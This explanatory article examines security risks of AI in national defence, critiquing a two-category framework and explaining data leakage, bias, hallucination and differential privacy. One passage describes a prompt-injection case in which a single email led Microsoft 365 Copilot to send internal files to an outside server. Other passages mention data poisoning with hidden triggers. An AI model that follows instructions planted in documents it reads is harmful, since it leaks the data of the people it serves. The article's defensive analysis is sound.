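# Security of AI systems in national defence: system weaknesses, deliberate attacks and mission impact

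## Defence AI and the basic terms of security risk

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, combine intelligence for commanders and find vehicles in drone footage. The security of these systems involves both computer security and military planning. It covers the systems' weaknesses, the people who might attack them, and how a failure would affect the military task that depends on them. *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications* (2025), by Corinne Yorkman and Mark Reith of the US Air Force Institute of Technology, divides the risks of defence large language models (LLMs) into weaknesses of the model itself and deliberate attacks by adversaries. (DoD is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Judging such a division requires some understanding of what the systems do and what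 security specialists mean by words like "threat" and "risk".

### The systems in use

A language-model assistant writes text in response to typed requests. In June 2024 the US Air Force gave its staff an assistant called NIPRGPT, named after NIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for unclassified work. Leaders feared that people would otherwise paste sensitive material into public chatbots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. About 700,000 people across the department had used NIPRGPT by the time the Air Force announced that it would shut the tool down on 31 December 2025. The Army had blocked it from Army networks in April 2025, citing concerns about cybersecurity and data handling.

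Its successor, GenAI.mil, opened to the whole department in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and versions of Grok and ChatGPT were added in August 2026. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the ChatGPT version supports unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, that about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform by September 2026 and that roughly half a million used it almost every day. A day later, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a figure of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The two counts conflict, but both far exceed the roughly 80,000 people who used generative AI in the department before.

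GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, but Mazol said that the department would extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that commercial models already run on some classified systems. In Russia, more than 2,000 defence ministry staff have access to the ministry's own language model, which they use to search and summarise legislation, and the ministry plans to connect it to internal orders and manuals, according to Inc. Russia.

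A decision-support system gathers and analyses information and proposes options to a commander, who decides. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US military. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), it grew out of a 2017 programme for labelling drone imagery and now draws on satellites, radar, drones and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. On the operator's screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes which weapon to assign to each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

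Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, had begun. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven also processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). These figures are officials' own counts of speed and volume, and they don't show how many identifications were correct, which matters more for security.

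Image recognition also runs outside such platforms, on board the weapon. After launch towards a general area, sometimes more than 100 miles away, Ukraine's Hornet drones can find and track targets by themselves. Their developers trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to an analyst quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). This autonomy is useful because Russian jamming cuts the radio link between drone and operator. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and steers towards a match. Another expert in the same article thought that operators would remain necessary for some time, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may stray and endanger friendly troops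 or civilians. In surveillance, the same technique picks out military equipment in drone video, and a person can check the result before anyone acts on it.

### How a language model works, and where it can go wrong

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. It does this by lowering the average penalty, −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave a probability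 of 0.01.

Training a language model introduces two weaknesses. The first comes from the training text. Anyone who can place material where developers collect it can influence the model, and the model can memorise sensitive passages and later reproduce them word for word. The second comes from the training objective, which rewards probable text whether or not it is true.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows requests instead of just continuing a text. This stage, called fine-tuning, can also adapt a model to a specialised field such as military logistics. The model also learns errors in the examples and the preferences of the people who rate its answers.

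The user sees only the question they typed, but the prompt the model receives usually also holds standing instructions from the organisation that runs the assistant, the conversation so far and any attached document. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and produces its answer one token at a time. Developers mark off the parts and train the model to treat them differently, but nothing in the model's construction enforces the distinction. A sentence inside a document can therefore act as an instruction. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security demonstrated this with a single email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, fetch a company's internal files and send them to an outside server. The user did not have to click on anything, as ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics* describes. Microsoft closed that path within days and reported no harm to customers.

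Many organisations also connect the model to a document store, because its training ended at some date and did not include their internal files. The technique, retrieval-augmented generation, works as follows:

1. Software cuts each document into passages and turns every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and looks for the closest passages.
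3. It pastes those passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them, often with references.

NIPRGPT worked this way. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes another example, Staff Sgt. Star, a US Army chatbot that answers recruiters' questions from a store of approved guidance. Retrieval ties answers to real documents, but it also adds weaknesses. Someone must decide what enters the store, and the passage that best matches a question may be out of date or unreliable. Unless the software checks each passage against the user's permissions, the assistant may quote a file the user has no right to open.

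AI systems also depend on their users to catch errors. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) warned that the system could give untruthful answers and made users responsible for checking them. How well this safeguard works depends on the user's time and knowledge. It is weaker for agents, which are models that can take actions such as filing a report or running a program, because an error may take effect before anyone has read it. Department staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026.

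### Asset, vulnerability, threat, likelihood, impact, risk

The usual vocabulary for such problems comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), particularly its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). The guide applies to any information system, with or without AI.

An asset is anything of value that could be harmed, such as data, a service or a person's safety. A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary could exploit or an accident could trigger. A threat is an actor or event that could cause harm. An actor's capability, intent and opportunity determine how serious a threat it poses. Threats can also be unintentional, such as a flood or a tired clerk who sends a file to the wrong address. Likelihood is the chance that a harmful event occurs and causes damage, and impact is the size of that damage. For a military organisation, the most important impact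 is mission impact, which is how much a system failure reduces the chance that a military task succeeds, or raises the task's cost.

In 2010, NIST defined risk as "typically a function of" an event's adverse impacts and its likelihood, a definition reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *NIST Risk Management Framework 2010*.

A hospital's payroll server shows how the terms fit together for an ordinary computer system. The server (the asset) runs software with a known flaw (the vulnerability). A criminal gang is searching the internet for machines with that flaw (the threat) and will probably find this one within weeks (the likelihood). If the gang locked the server, the staff would go unpaid for a month (the impact).

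In one example, a language model serves as a headquarters assistant and answers questions from a store that includes personnel files (the asset). Its search software does not check who is allowed to read each file (the vulnerability). An intruder with a stolen password wants officers' home addresses (the threat). Stolen passwords are common enough to make an attempt plausible (the likelihood), and disclosure would put families in danger (the impact).

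Teaching material often turns the definition of risk into a multiplication. Rolling Thunder Security, a site for students, informally multiplies threat source, threat event, vulnerability, likelihood and impact. This is harmless as a memory aid, but as a calculation it counts some factors twice, because the likelihood of a successful attack already depends on who is attacking and what weakness they find. Even multiplying only likelihood by impact can mislead. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 working hours and a 50 per cent chance of losing 20 both give an expected loss of 10 hours, but a commander who could absorb the smaller loss and not the larger one would be wrong to treat the two risks alike.

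Definitions of risk also differ in their starting point. NIST's glossary lists several from different publications. One is based on the probability and harm of "the exercise of a vulnerability", while another is based on the probability and harm of a threat. Both often describe the same event, such as a burglar (the threat) climbing through an unlocked window (the vulnerability).

### What sets defence apart

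Defence is unusual in that classified data, state adversaries, time pressure and lethal consequences can all affect the same system. Other sectors face some of these conditions. Hospitals, for example, run machines that can kill, and banks contend with hackers who work for governments.

Governments classify information whose disclosure would damage national security, and they keep it on separate networks. Mazol said the department cannot use computing power from commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, and Yorkman and Reith expect that a model trained on classified text would itself be subject to classification. Summaries are also a problem, because a combination of facts can be more sensitive than any one of them. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example in which an assistant with access to maintenance schedules, supply data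 and deployment information could work out which units would be least ready for action in the next 60 days, although no single document contained that assessment.

The adversaries include states, whose intelligence services can spend years and large sums on one target. Public evidence of their attacks is uneven. Russian jamming of Ukrainian drones is well established. For language models, Yorkman and Reith argue from great-power competition, but they base their account of deliberate attacks on research and plausible consequences, not on a recorded attack by a state. A defence organisation still has reason to prepare for such attacks, since both the victim and the attacker would have motives to keep one quiet, but its preparations are not evidence of how often they happen.

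Time pressure limits how much people can check. Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of about one every three minutes. Any checking procedure has to keep up with that rate, but many people worked in parallel, so the figure does not show how much time anyone had for a particular target.

Some errors in defence AI can kill people. Palantir maintains that humans select and approve the targets in Maven. OpenAI's contracts with the department exclude using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such rules keep a person between the software and the weapon, but that person may still be working from a summary or marked-up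 image that the software produced.

### An assistant for a planning cell

Much of the debate concerns uses less dramatic than targeting. Yorkman and Reith list synthesising intelligence reports and summarising classified documents among the uses of language models in defence, and a US Pacific Air Forces team demonstrated report summarisation at a hackathon. A fictional assistant that does this kind of work makes the basic terms of security risk easier to apply.

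The assistant serves a planning cell, a small group of staff officers at a military headquarters who work out options for the commander. It is a commercial language model on a classified network, with an attached document store. The classified documents in the store are reports from human sources, intercepted communications and written assessments of satellite images. The open-source documents, which anyone could obtain, are news articles, public social media posts and shipping notices. Software copies the open-source documents from the internet onto the classified network every few hours, and each document keeps a label with its origin, date and classification.

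Every morning an intelligence analyst in the cell asks for a one-page summary of the past day's reporting on the area of the next operation. The retrieval software selects passages from both streams, and the model writes the page with a reference after each statement. The analyst reads it, opens some of the underlying reports, makes corrections and passes it on. The planners use it, along with maps, weather forecasts and reports from their own units, to draft two or three courses of action, from which the commander chooses. The assistant only produces the page, and it cannot send messages or control any weapon.

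## The two-category framework and where it comes from

Yorkman and Reith published their two-category risk framework in June 2025 in the proceedings of the European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security. Yorkman was then a master's candidate in systems engineering and Reith an assistant professor of computer science. They state that the views are their own, so the framework is not department policy.

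Their paper is an eight-page literature survey. They ran no experiment and offer no method for scoring or ranking risks. They also don't explain how they searched for the works they cite, so a reader can't tell whether the list of risks is complete. A survey of this kind can show that researchers have described a risk, but not how often it occurs in defence systems.

### Definitions and listed risks

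Yorkman and Reith define vulnerability-centric risks as "systemic weaknesses within LLMs" and threat-centric risks as "external adversarial threats". They later describe threat-centric risks as deliberate efforts to manipulate, corrupt or deceive "using LLM capabilities". That wording covers both attacks on a model and adversaries who use one as a tool. One of their examples is an adversary who uses manipulated prompts to generate false intelligence reports or propaganda.

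| Category | Risk | Harm that Yorkman and Reith foresee | Main countermeasures they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability-centric | Data leakage | Disclosure of secrets or service members' personal data; loss of trust | Removing sensitive text before training, access controls, encryption, monitoring of outputs |
| Vulnerability-centric | Unintended bias | Discriminatory targeting, wrong mission priorities, poor allocation of resources | Balanced training data, red teaming (testing by playing the attacker), bias detection |
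| Vulnerability-centric | Misinformation and hallucination, including misalignment with policy | Decisions based on false information; answers that break the organisation's rules | Fine-tuning, human review, retrieval of verified documents, staff training |
| Threat-centric | Prompt manipulation and adversarial inputs | False reports, operational confusion | Monitoring of outputs, training on hostile prompts, red teaming |
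| Threat-centric | Data poisoning and model corruption | Compromised intelligence, hidden triggers that an adversary can use later | Isolated training environment, checks on data and model updates |

Misalignment is hard to place in this framework. Yorkman and Reith first present it as a separate weakness and then treat it as a subset of misinformation, even though they accept that a misaligned answer may be factually correct. For example, a summary that accurately named a secret source would break the rules but would not misinform anyone.

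The vulnerability category also involves adversaries. Yorkman and Reith begin their account of vulnerabilities by citing a survey by Yao and colleagues for the point that the architecture of language models creates weaknesses adversaries can exploit. Both categories therefore include risks that involve an attacker, and they differ in where the description of a risk begins.

### Gaps and research agenda

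Yorkman and Reith judge that current countermeasures have reduced these weaknesses, though they give no figures. Many of the gaps they name concern conditions in the field. Software that monitors a model's answers often lacks the speed and accuracy to catch an attack during a critical mission. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile inputs to teach it to resist them, needs computing power that remote units may not have, and it often doesn't account for the complexities of military language. Many older defence systems can't support a modern model or its safeguards.

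Other gaps are limits of the technology. They report that, at the time of writing, no design provably prevented a model from memorising and leaking private information. Balancing the training data to reduce bias can also make a model less accurate. Their example is Google's Gemini, which generated pictures of historical figures with the wrong race.

For future research, Yorkman and Reith recommend training methods that protect private data, defences that adapt as attacks change, and automatic checks that a model's answers comply with department policy. They also want people to oversee sensitive uses and staff to learn the models' limits. Their agenda doesn't include measuring how much a failure would harm a mission. They say defence uses require "near-perfect reliability", particularly where a mission depends on the answer, but they don't explain how an organisation would identify those uses.

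### The case for two categories

Yorkman and Reith defend the division mainly by citing precedent. They argue that analysts commonly approach risk from both perspectives, that established standards name both vulnerabilities and threats, and that US doctrine stresses both resilience and action against threats. Even if every premise held, the argument would show only that both ideas belong in a risk assessment, not that they are sufficient or that each risk belongs under one of them.

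The premise about common practice is sound as far as it goes. Yorkman and Reith cite a 2018 paper by Silva and Jacob, whose title announces a "mission-centric" assessment, itself a different perspective from the two. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which they don't cite, supports the premise too, but in it NIST describes three perspectives, or orientations:

- A threat-oriented analysis starts with the people or events that could cause harm. The analyst builds scenarios from them and looks for the weaknesses that each scenario would exploit.
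- A vulnerability-oriented analysis starts with weaknesses in the system or its surroundings. The analyst asks what events could exploit them, and with what consequences.
- An asset/impact-oriented analysis starts with the losses that matter most and the assets that are most critical. The analyst works back to the events and actors that could bring those losses about.

The fictional planning cell's assistant draws on news articles and shipping notices from the internet. Suppose nobody vets them. A threat-oriented analyst might begin with a foreign intelligence service that wants to mislead the planners, and think of a forged shipping notice. A vulnerability-oriented analyst might begin with the lack of vetting, and think of both the forgery and an honest mistake in a newspaper. An analyst who began with impact might ask what would lead the commander to send ships to a mined port. The answers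 would include both of those, an out-of-date intelligence report, and a sentence the model had made up.

All three analysts consider the same factors, but each in a different order. The starting point can cause an analyst to miss some risks, so NIST advises adding a second orientation, for example by pairing threat with asset/impact. Yorkman and Reith pair threat with vulnerability, so neither of their starting points is the harm that an organisation most needs to avoid.

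Yorkman and Reith also turned NIST's starting points for analysis into headings. In NIST's scheme, the forged shipping notice is a single risk that an analyst can identify from any of three starting points. With their headings, someone has to decide whether it belongs under attacks or misinformation.

NIST's guide covers federal information systems other than national security systems. It is not binding on national security systems, which include classified military networks and matter most here, and the officials responsible for those systems must approve its use. The guide is useful for defence because its method is clear.

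### The standards they cite

Yorkman and Reith do appeal to another NIST publication, the Cybersecurity Framework. Their reference list includes NIST's separate framework on AI risk but not this one, though version 2.0 was current when they wrote. In that version, NIST (2024) sets out results that any organisation should aim for. Under risk assessment, the organisation identifies the weaknesses in its assets and the internal and external threats to it. It records how likely the threats are to exploit the weaknesses and what the impact could be, then uses all this information to decide which risks to deal with first.

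Yorkman and Reith are right that vulnerabilities and threats are key factors in the Cybersecurity Framework, but these are only two of the four. NIST also expects an organisation to rank its assets partly by their impact on the mission. Yorkman and Reith's definition refers only to external threats, while NIST also includes internal ones, so their definition has no obvious place for a disloyal analyst with a valid password.

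Their other standard is ISO/IEC 27005, the international guidance on managing information security risk. They cite the 2022 edition and say it has six key components, one of which, risk identification, includes the analysis of vulnerabilities and threats. This description fits the previous edition, from 2018, better. PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, a training body's comparison of the two editions, lists five main stages in the newer process: establishing the context, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. The 2018 edition also had a stage for accepting risk, which may explain the count of six. It listed identifying threats and identifying vulnerabilities as separate activities within risk identification, which the 2022 edition no longer does.

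The 2022 edition also makes a two-way division, but between event-based and asset-based approaches. An event-based approach considers in broad terms the sources of risk and what they might do to the organisation. An asset-based approach examines particular assets in detail, along with their weaknesses and the threats to them. The table of contents of Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the Australian and New Zealand adoption of the standard, lists examples of threats and vulnerabilities together under the asset-based approach.

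The standard's definitions also connect the two ideas. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) associates information security risk with the potential that threats will exploit vulnerabilities and cause harm. The 2022 edition also introduced the "risk scenario", a sequence of events that leads from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence. For the planning cell, an analyst would record the sequence from the forger through the unvetted documents to the misdirected ships as a single risk.

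### Doctrine and a mistaken reference

To support their premise about doctrine, Yorkman and Reith cite Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-12, on cyberspace operations, which they date to 2011. One service's publication is weak evidence for a claim about the whole department, and a text from 2011 predates the models in question by years.

The inference from doctrine is also weak. Resilience usually means that an organisation can keep working, or recover quickly, after a failure. Repairing a model's weaknesses helps with that, but so does having a second source of intelligence or staff who have practised working without the assistant. An emphasis on resilience is therefore at least as good a reason to study the effects of a failure as to list a model's weaknesses.

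Yorkman and Reith's reference for the definition of vulnerability-centric risk contains an error. They cite a 2023 preprint by Ganguli and colleagues titled *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Assess Risks and Vulnerabilities*, but the preprint number they give belongs to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They probably meant *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, which has the same lead author and a similar title.

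The 2022 paper offers some support for the definition. Near the start, Ganguli and colleagues list harmful behaviours of language models, including social bias, leaks of personal information from training data and the spreading of falsehoods. These match the three weaknesses that Yorkman and Reith name. But the list also includes aiding disinformation campaigns, so it mixes weaknesses with hostile use. For the study, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers to provoke models into harmful answers, and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks. If this is the intended source, the evidence cited for the category of internal weaknesses came from people acting as attackers.

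Yorkman and Reith declare that they used ChatGPT for background research and for summarising sources before they reviewed those sources thoroughly. Language models sometimes invent plausible references, but people also mix up references, and the declaration doesn't show which caused the error here. The error does little to weaken the claim that models leak data, show bias and state falsehoods, since other research supports it. But the work cited for the category contains no clear precedent for it, so the definition is best read as Yorkman and Reith's own.

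### What the framework kept and what it left out

NIST lists threat, vulnerability, predisposing condition, likelihood and impact as typical factors in a risk assessment. Yorkman and Reith built their categories from two of these, vulnerability and threat, but limited threats to deliberate acts. Accidents, which NIST includes among threats, can therefore appear in their scheme only as part of the description of a vulnerability.

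A predisposing condition is a circumstance that makes harm more or less likely once something has gone wrong or an attack has begun. For example, keeping a system off outside networks lowers the chance of damage from a network attack. The framework does not include such conditions, although Yorkman and Reith recommend an isolated environment for training.

Yorkman and Reith don't address likelihood at all. They discuss adversaries in general, without assessing the intent or capability of any particular one. They do cover impact by describing the harms they foresee from each risk, but they don't estimate how severe those harms would be or compare them. For example, a leaked maintenance manual and a leaked war plan would both count as data leakage.

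Yorkman and Reith also mostly leave out the links between threats and vulnerabilities. They discuss weaknesses and attacks in separate sections and don't map one onto the other. Their explanation of prompt manipulation depends on the model's sensitivity to phrasing, a weakness they don't list among the vulnerability-centric risks. NIST cautions against pairing each threat with a single vulnerability, because an event can exploit several weaknesses and different kinds of event can exploit the same one. It recommends scenarios that trace how weaknesses combine.

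These omissions are reasonable in a survey. Likelihood and impact depend on a particular system, its users and its enemies, so a review of the general literature can't supply them. A defence organisation that adopts the two headings still has to assess likelihood and impact for its own systems.

### Two other divisions

Other writers on military AI make a similar distinction but define the categories slightly differently. Puscas wrote *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), to help states discuss measures that build confidence between them. Among the risks of the technology itself, Puscas separates safety risks, which come from inherent limits of AI systems, from cybersecurity risks, which are intentional attacks.

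Puscas distinguishes safety failures from cybersecurity problems by intent. A safety failure is unintended, even if careless handling of data contributed to it. A computer-vision system that fails to recognise a ship in bad weather has a safety problem, but the same error is a cybersecurity problem if someone caused it deliberately. Yorkman and Reith's category of weaknesses does not depend on intent, because a weakness exists whether or not anyone exploits it.

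This difference affects how data extraction is classified. Puscas classifies attempts to infer a model's training data from its answers as confidentiality attacks. Yorkman and Reith list data leakage as a weakness and define it as inadvertent disclosure, but they explain it with research by Carlini and colleagues showing that models can reproduce training text in response to specific prompts. Puscas would classify this as an attack if an adversary chose the prompts.

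Puscas also adds a group for human–machine interaction, which covers failures that occur while the system works as designed, such as an operator trusting it too much. Yorkman and Reith mention users who accept false answers without checking them, but only as a factor that makes hallucination worse. Puscas accepts that the groups overlap, and puts effects on global security in a separate cluster: miscalculation, escalation and weapons proliferation.

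One of Puscas's scenarios connects the two clusters. A surveillance drone's navigation software fails over cluttered terrain, the drone strays across a tense border, and the neighbouring state may take the intrusion for an attack. The scenario is hypothetical and gives no probabilities, but it traces a technical fault to its consequences, a step that Yorkman and Reith's categories do not include.

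The European Defence Agency's Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID) Working Group separates security risks from safety risks, but also uses a second arrangement. A risk annex to its *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) treats security risks as attacks, with a focus on image recognition: altered inputs that deceive a trained model, poisoning during training, and queries that extract information about the model or its data. Safety risks are those that may affect people, equipment or the environment, and they can come from malfunction, human error or bad design.

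This distinction is less clear than Puscas's, because the group defines security by the presence of an attacker and safety partly by what may be harmed. An attack that made an autonomous vehicle crash would fit both definitions. The group also includes protection against malicious tampering with data in safety, but treats it as a security matter elsewhere in the annex.

In the rest of the annex, the TAID Working Group largely drops the split and arranges the risks by stage in a system's life, from design through development to deployment. It adds a group for social and organisational risks, such as the loss of skills among operators who rely on AI. Poisoning attacks and a model's unknown behaviour in rare situations both fall under development, although only poisoning involves an enemy. Engineers can use this arrangement to see when to act, which they cannot do with a weakness/attack split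 or a safety/security split.

Most entries also state the damage, the qualities to measure and the countermeasures. The damage is usually to the system's performance. Poisoning, for instance, makes misclassification more likely once the system is in use. How much a misclassification matters depends on the task. In its advice on validation, the group notes that an error in one frame of a video might not compromise the application, while the same error in the only photograph taken can lead to a wrong prediction.

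## Vulnerability-centric risks: weaknesses of the system itself

Yorkman and Reith describe four weaknesses that can do harm without an attacker: data leakage, bias, hallucination, and output that departs from the organisation's policy. The last two have different causes and need different tests. All four come largely from the way developers train language models. The evidence for them varies in quality. The mathematics of hallucination is well developed, but researchers who measure bias between countries still disagree about what an unbiased answer would look like.

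### Data leakage

Most sentences follow patterns that recur across millions of documents, so a language model can learn to predict them without storing any one of them. A home address or a radio frequency follows no pattern, and the model can predict it only by storing it in the weights. A leak then happens in three steps:

1. A document with a one-off detail enters the training data.
2. Each time training passes over the document, it adjusts the weights to make that detail more probable after the words that precede it. Extra copies of the document strengthen the effect.
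3. Later, a user happens to type similar words. The model gives the stored detail a high probability and prints it.

A model can disclose secret information from its training data to a user who may not have wanted it. The model recalls this information by the same process it uses to recall the capital of France, so the disclosure is not a malfunction. The training objective contains no term for secrecy.

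The planning cell's assistant is a commercial model whose developer trained it outside the classified network, so its weights hold no classified reports. That would change if the headquarters fine-tuned it on old reports to teach it the house style. An officer elsewhere who received a copy of the tuned model could ask for a sample report and get the name of a real source. A simpler leak occurs when the model copies a sentence from a human-source report in the document store onto the morning page, which goes to planners who have no right to read that report.

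Each of the usual remedies solves only part of this problem. Removing sensitive text before training works only for text the software recognises, and names are easier to recognise than sentences that identify someone by their circumstances. Encryption during training protects the data from the people who handle it, but the finished model can still reproduce what it has memorised. Yorkman and Reith add that a model sometimes needs the sensitive information to be useful, in which case an organisation can only control who uses the model and what it is connected to.

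Differential privacy is the one remedy with a formal guarantee. Take two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by a single document, and a training procedure *M* that involves some randomness. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

In words, adding or removing one document can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^*ε*, apart from a small allowance *δ*. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. Yorkman and Reith describe the technique as adding random noise to a database's answers. When training a language model, engineers usually cap how far any one document can move the weights at each step, then add enough noise to the weight updates to hide a movement of that size.

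Suppose that only one report in the training data names the village where a source meets a handler, and that the region has 1,000 equally plausible villages. A model trained without the report would name the right village 1 time in 1,000. Ignoring *δ*, training on the report can raise this to at most 2.7 times in 1,000 with *ε* = 1, and 148 times in 1,000 with *ε* = 5. With *ε* = 8, the formula gives a limit above 100 per cent, which provides no useful guarantee.

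The same arithmetic shows the loss of accuracy. With *ε* = 1, an authorised officer who needs to know the village gets an answer no better than an intruder would. The loss is greatest for facts that few documents mention and smaller for patterns that thousands of documents share. For simple counts, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/*ε*, so with *ε* = 0.1 a published count is wrong by 10 on average. That error hardly matters in a count of 12,000 soldiers, but it makes a count of 12 missile launchers useless.

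Private training has two further limits for defence. First, the guarantee applies to one document, but intelligence files repeat the same information. If ten reports name the village, the exponent becomes 10*ε*, and even *ε* = 1 no longer protects it. Second, private training does not protect the document store, because passages from the store are added to the prompt after training has finished. The headquarters therefore needs ordinary permission checks on the passages that go into the prompt and on the people who receive the page.

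### Bias

Bias arises from patterns in the training text. If most articles that mention a country's navy describe it as a threat, the model learns that words describing a threat are likely to follow that navy's name. Clear evidence in the prompt can outweigh this association, but the association influences the answer more when the evidence is thin or ambiguous.

In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) distinguish two meanings of "bias". It can be a gap between a model's output and the world as it is, or between the output and the world as it should be. Research on race and gender mostly uses the second meaning, under which a model should treat all groups alike. Choi and colleagues use the first for countries, because states do behave differently and an analyst needs to know how.

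The researchers tested four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B, a small Mistral model and Qwen3-30B) on 722 records from the United Nations Security Council. All four are small or old by the standards of late 2026. In one test, the model played a permanent member of the Council and voted on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. The researchers compared its votes with the real ones, adding a point when the model voted for a resolution the country had opposed, subtracting a point for the reverse, and using half points for abstentions. A score of zero means no overall tilt.

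All four models overstated the Western members' support. The United States scored between 16 and 24.5, the United Kingdom between 13.2 and 21.3, and France between 13.5 and 19. GPT-4o-mini gave China and Russia −30 each, while the other three models gave them between −4.8 and 9.2. Part of the shift for Western members may reflect a general leaning towards "yes", since the models also slightly overstated support among ten non-permanent members. The results are still good evidence of bias in the first sense, because the answers can be compared with a true record.

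Another test by Choi and colleagues is more striking but less convincing. They took about 650 resolutions that the Council had adopted, falsely told the models that each had been vetoed, and asked which permanent member had probably done it. The models named Russia in 37 to 89 per cent of cases and the United Kingdom almost never. GPT-4o-mini named the United States even more often than Russia. Choi and colleagues count all these answers as bias because nobody vetoed the resolutions. But Russia, counting the Soviet Union, has cast more vetoes than any other member, so a well-informed diplomat forced to guess would often name it too.

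A model's military advice can depend on which country it is advising. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 76 crisis scenarios with unnamed states, then named each of nine nuclear-armed countries in turn as the state the model was advising and left the rest of the text unchanged. Eight models answered every version five times. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States.

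Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so different advice for Pakistan may be sound. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The experiment shows that the country's name changes the advice, but not which advice is right.

The direction of the effect also depends on the test. An earlier study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. In the nuclear scenarios, the United States received the most restrained advice. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't contradict each other, but a headquarters couldn't infer the direction of its own assistant's bias from either result.

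In the planning cell, bias would probably appear in the choice of words. For example, if two reports describe warships leaving port without notice, the morning page might call one departure "provocative" and the other "routine" because the ships belong to different countries. The analyst may not notice, since each sentence is defensible on its own. To test for this, the cell could follow Jensen and colleagues by swapping the countries' names in a batch of old reports, rerunning the summaries and comparing the wording.

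Yorkman and Reith call balancing the training data a cornerstone, but whether this remedy is suitable depends on what an organisation means by bias. It suits a model that should treat people alike whatever their ethnicity. Balancing data about states, however, could remove real differences that planners need to know about, such as one navy's habit of harassing fishing boats.

### Hallucination

A model can produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by comparing writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid.

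Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training data and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test. It passes a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *κ*

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and the misclassification rate is its share of wrong verdicts on the test. |*V*| is the number of valid statements, which is usually far smaller than |*E*|. The last term, *κ*, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training data, and training pushes it towards zero. So a model that misjudges 10 per cent of the test must get at least about 20 per cent of its own statements wrong.

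Misjudgements are unavoidable where the facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, a newly trained model should invent at least 20 per cent of birthdays. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often. In military text, a model can learn the rank structure because it follows rules, but it cannot work out from a pattern where a particular fuel depot was last Tuesday.

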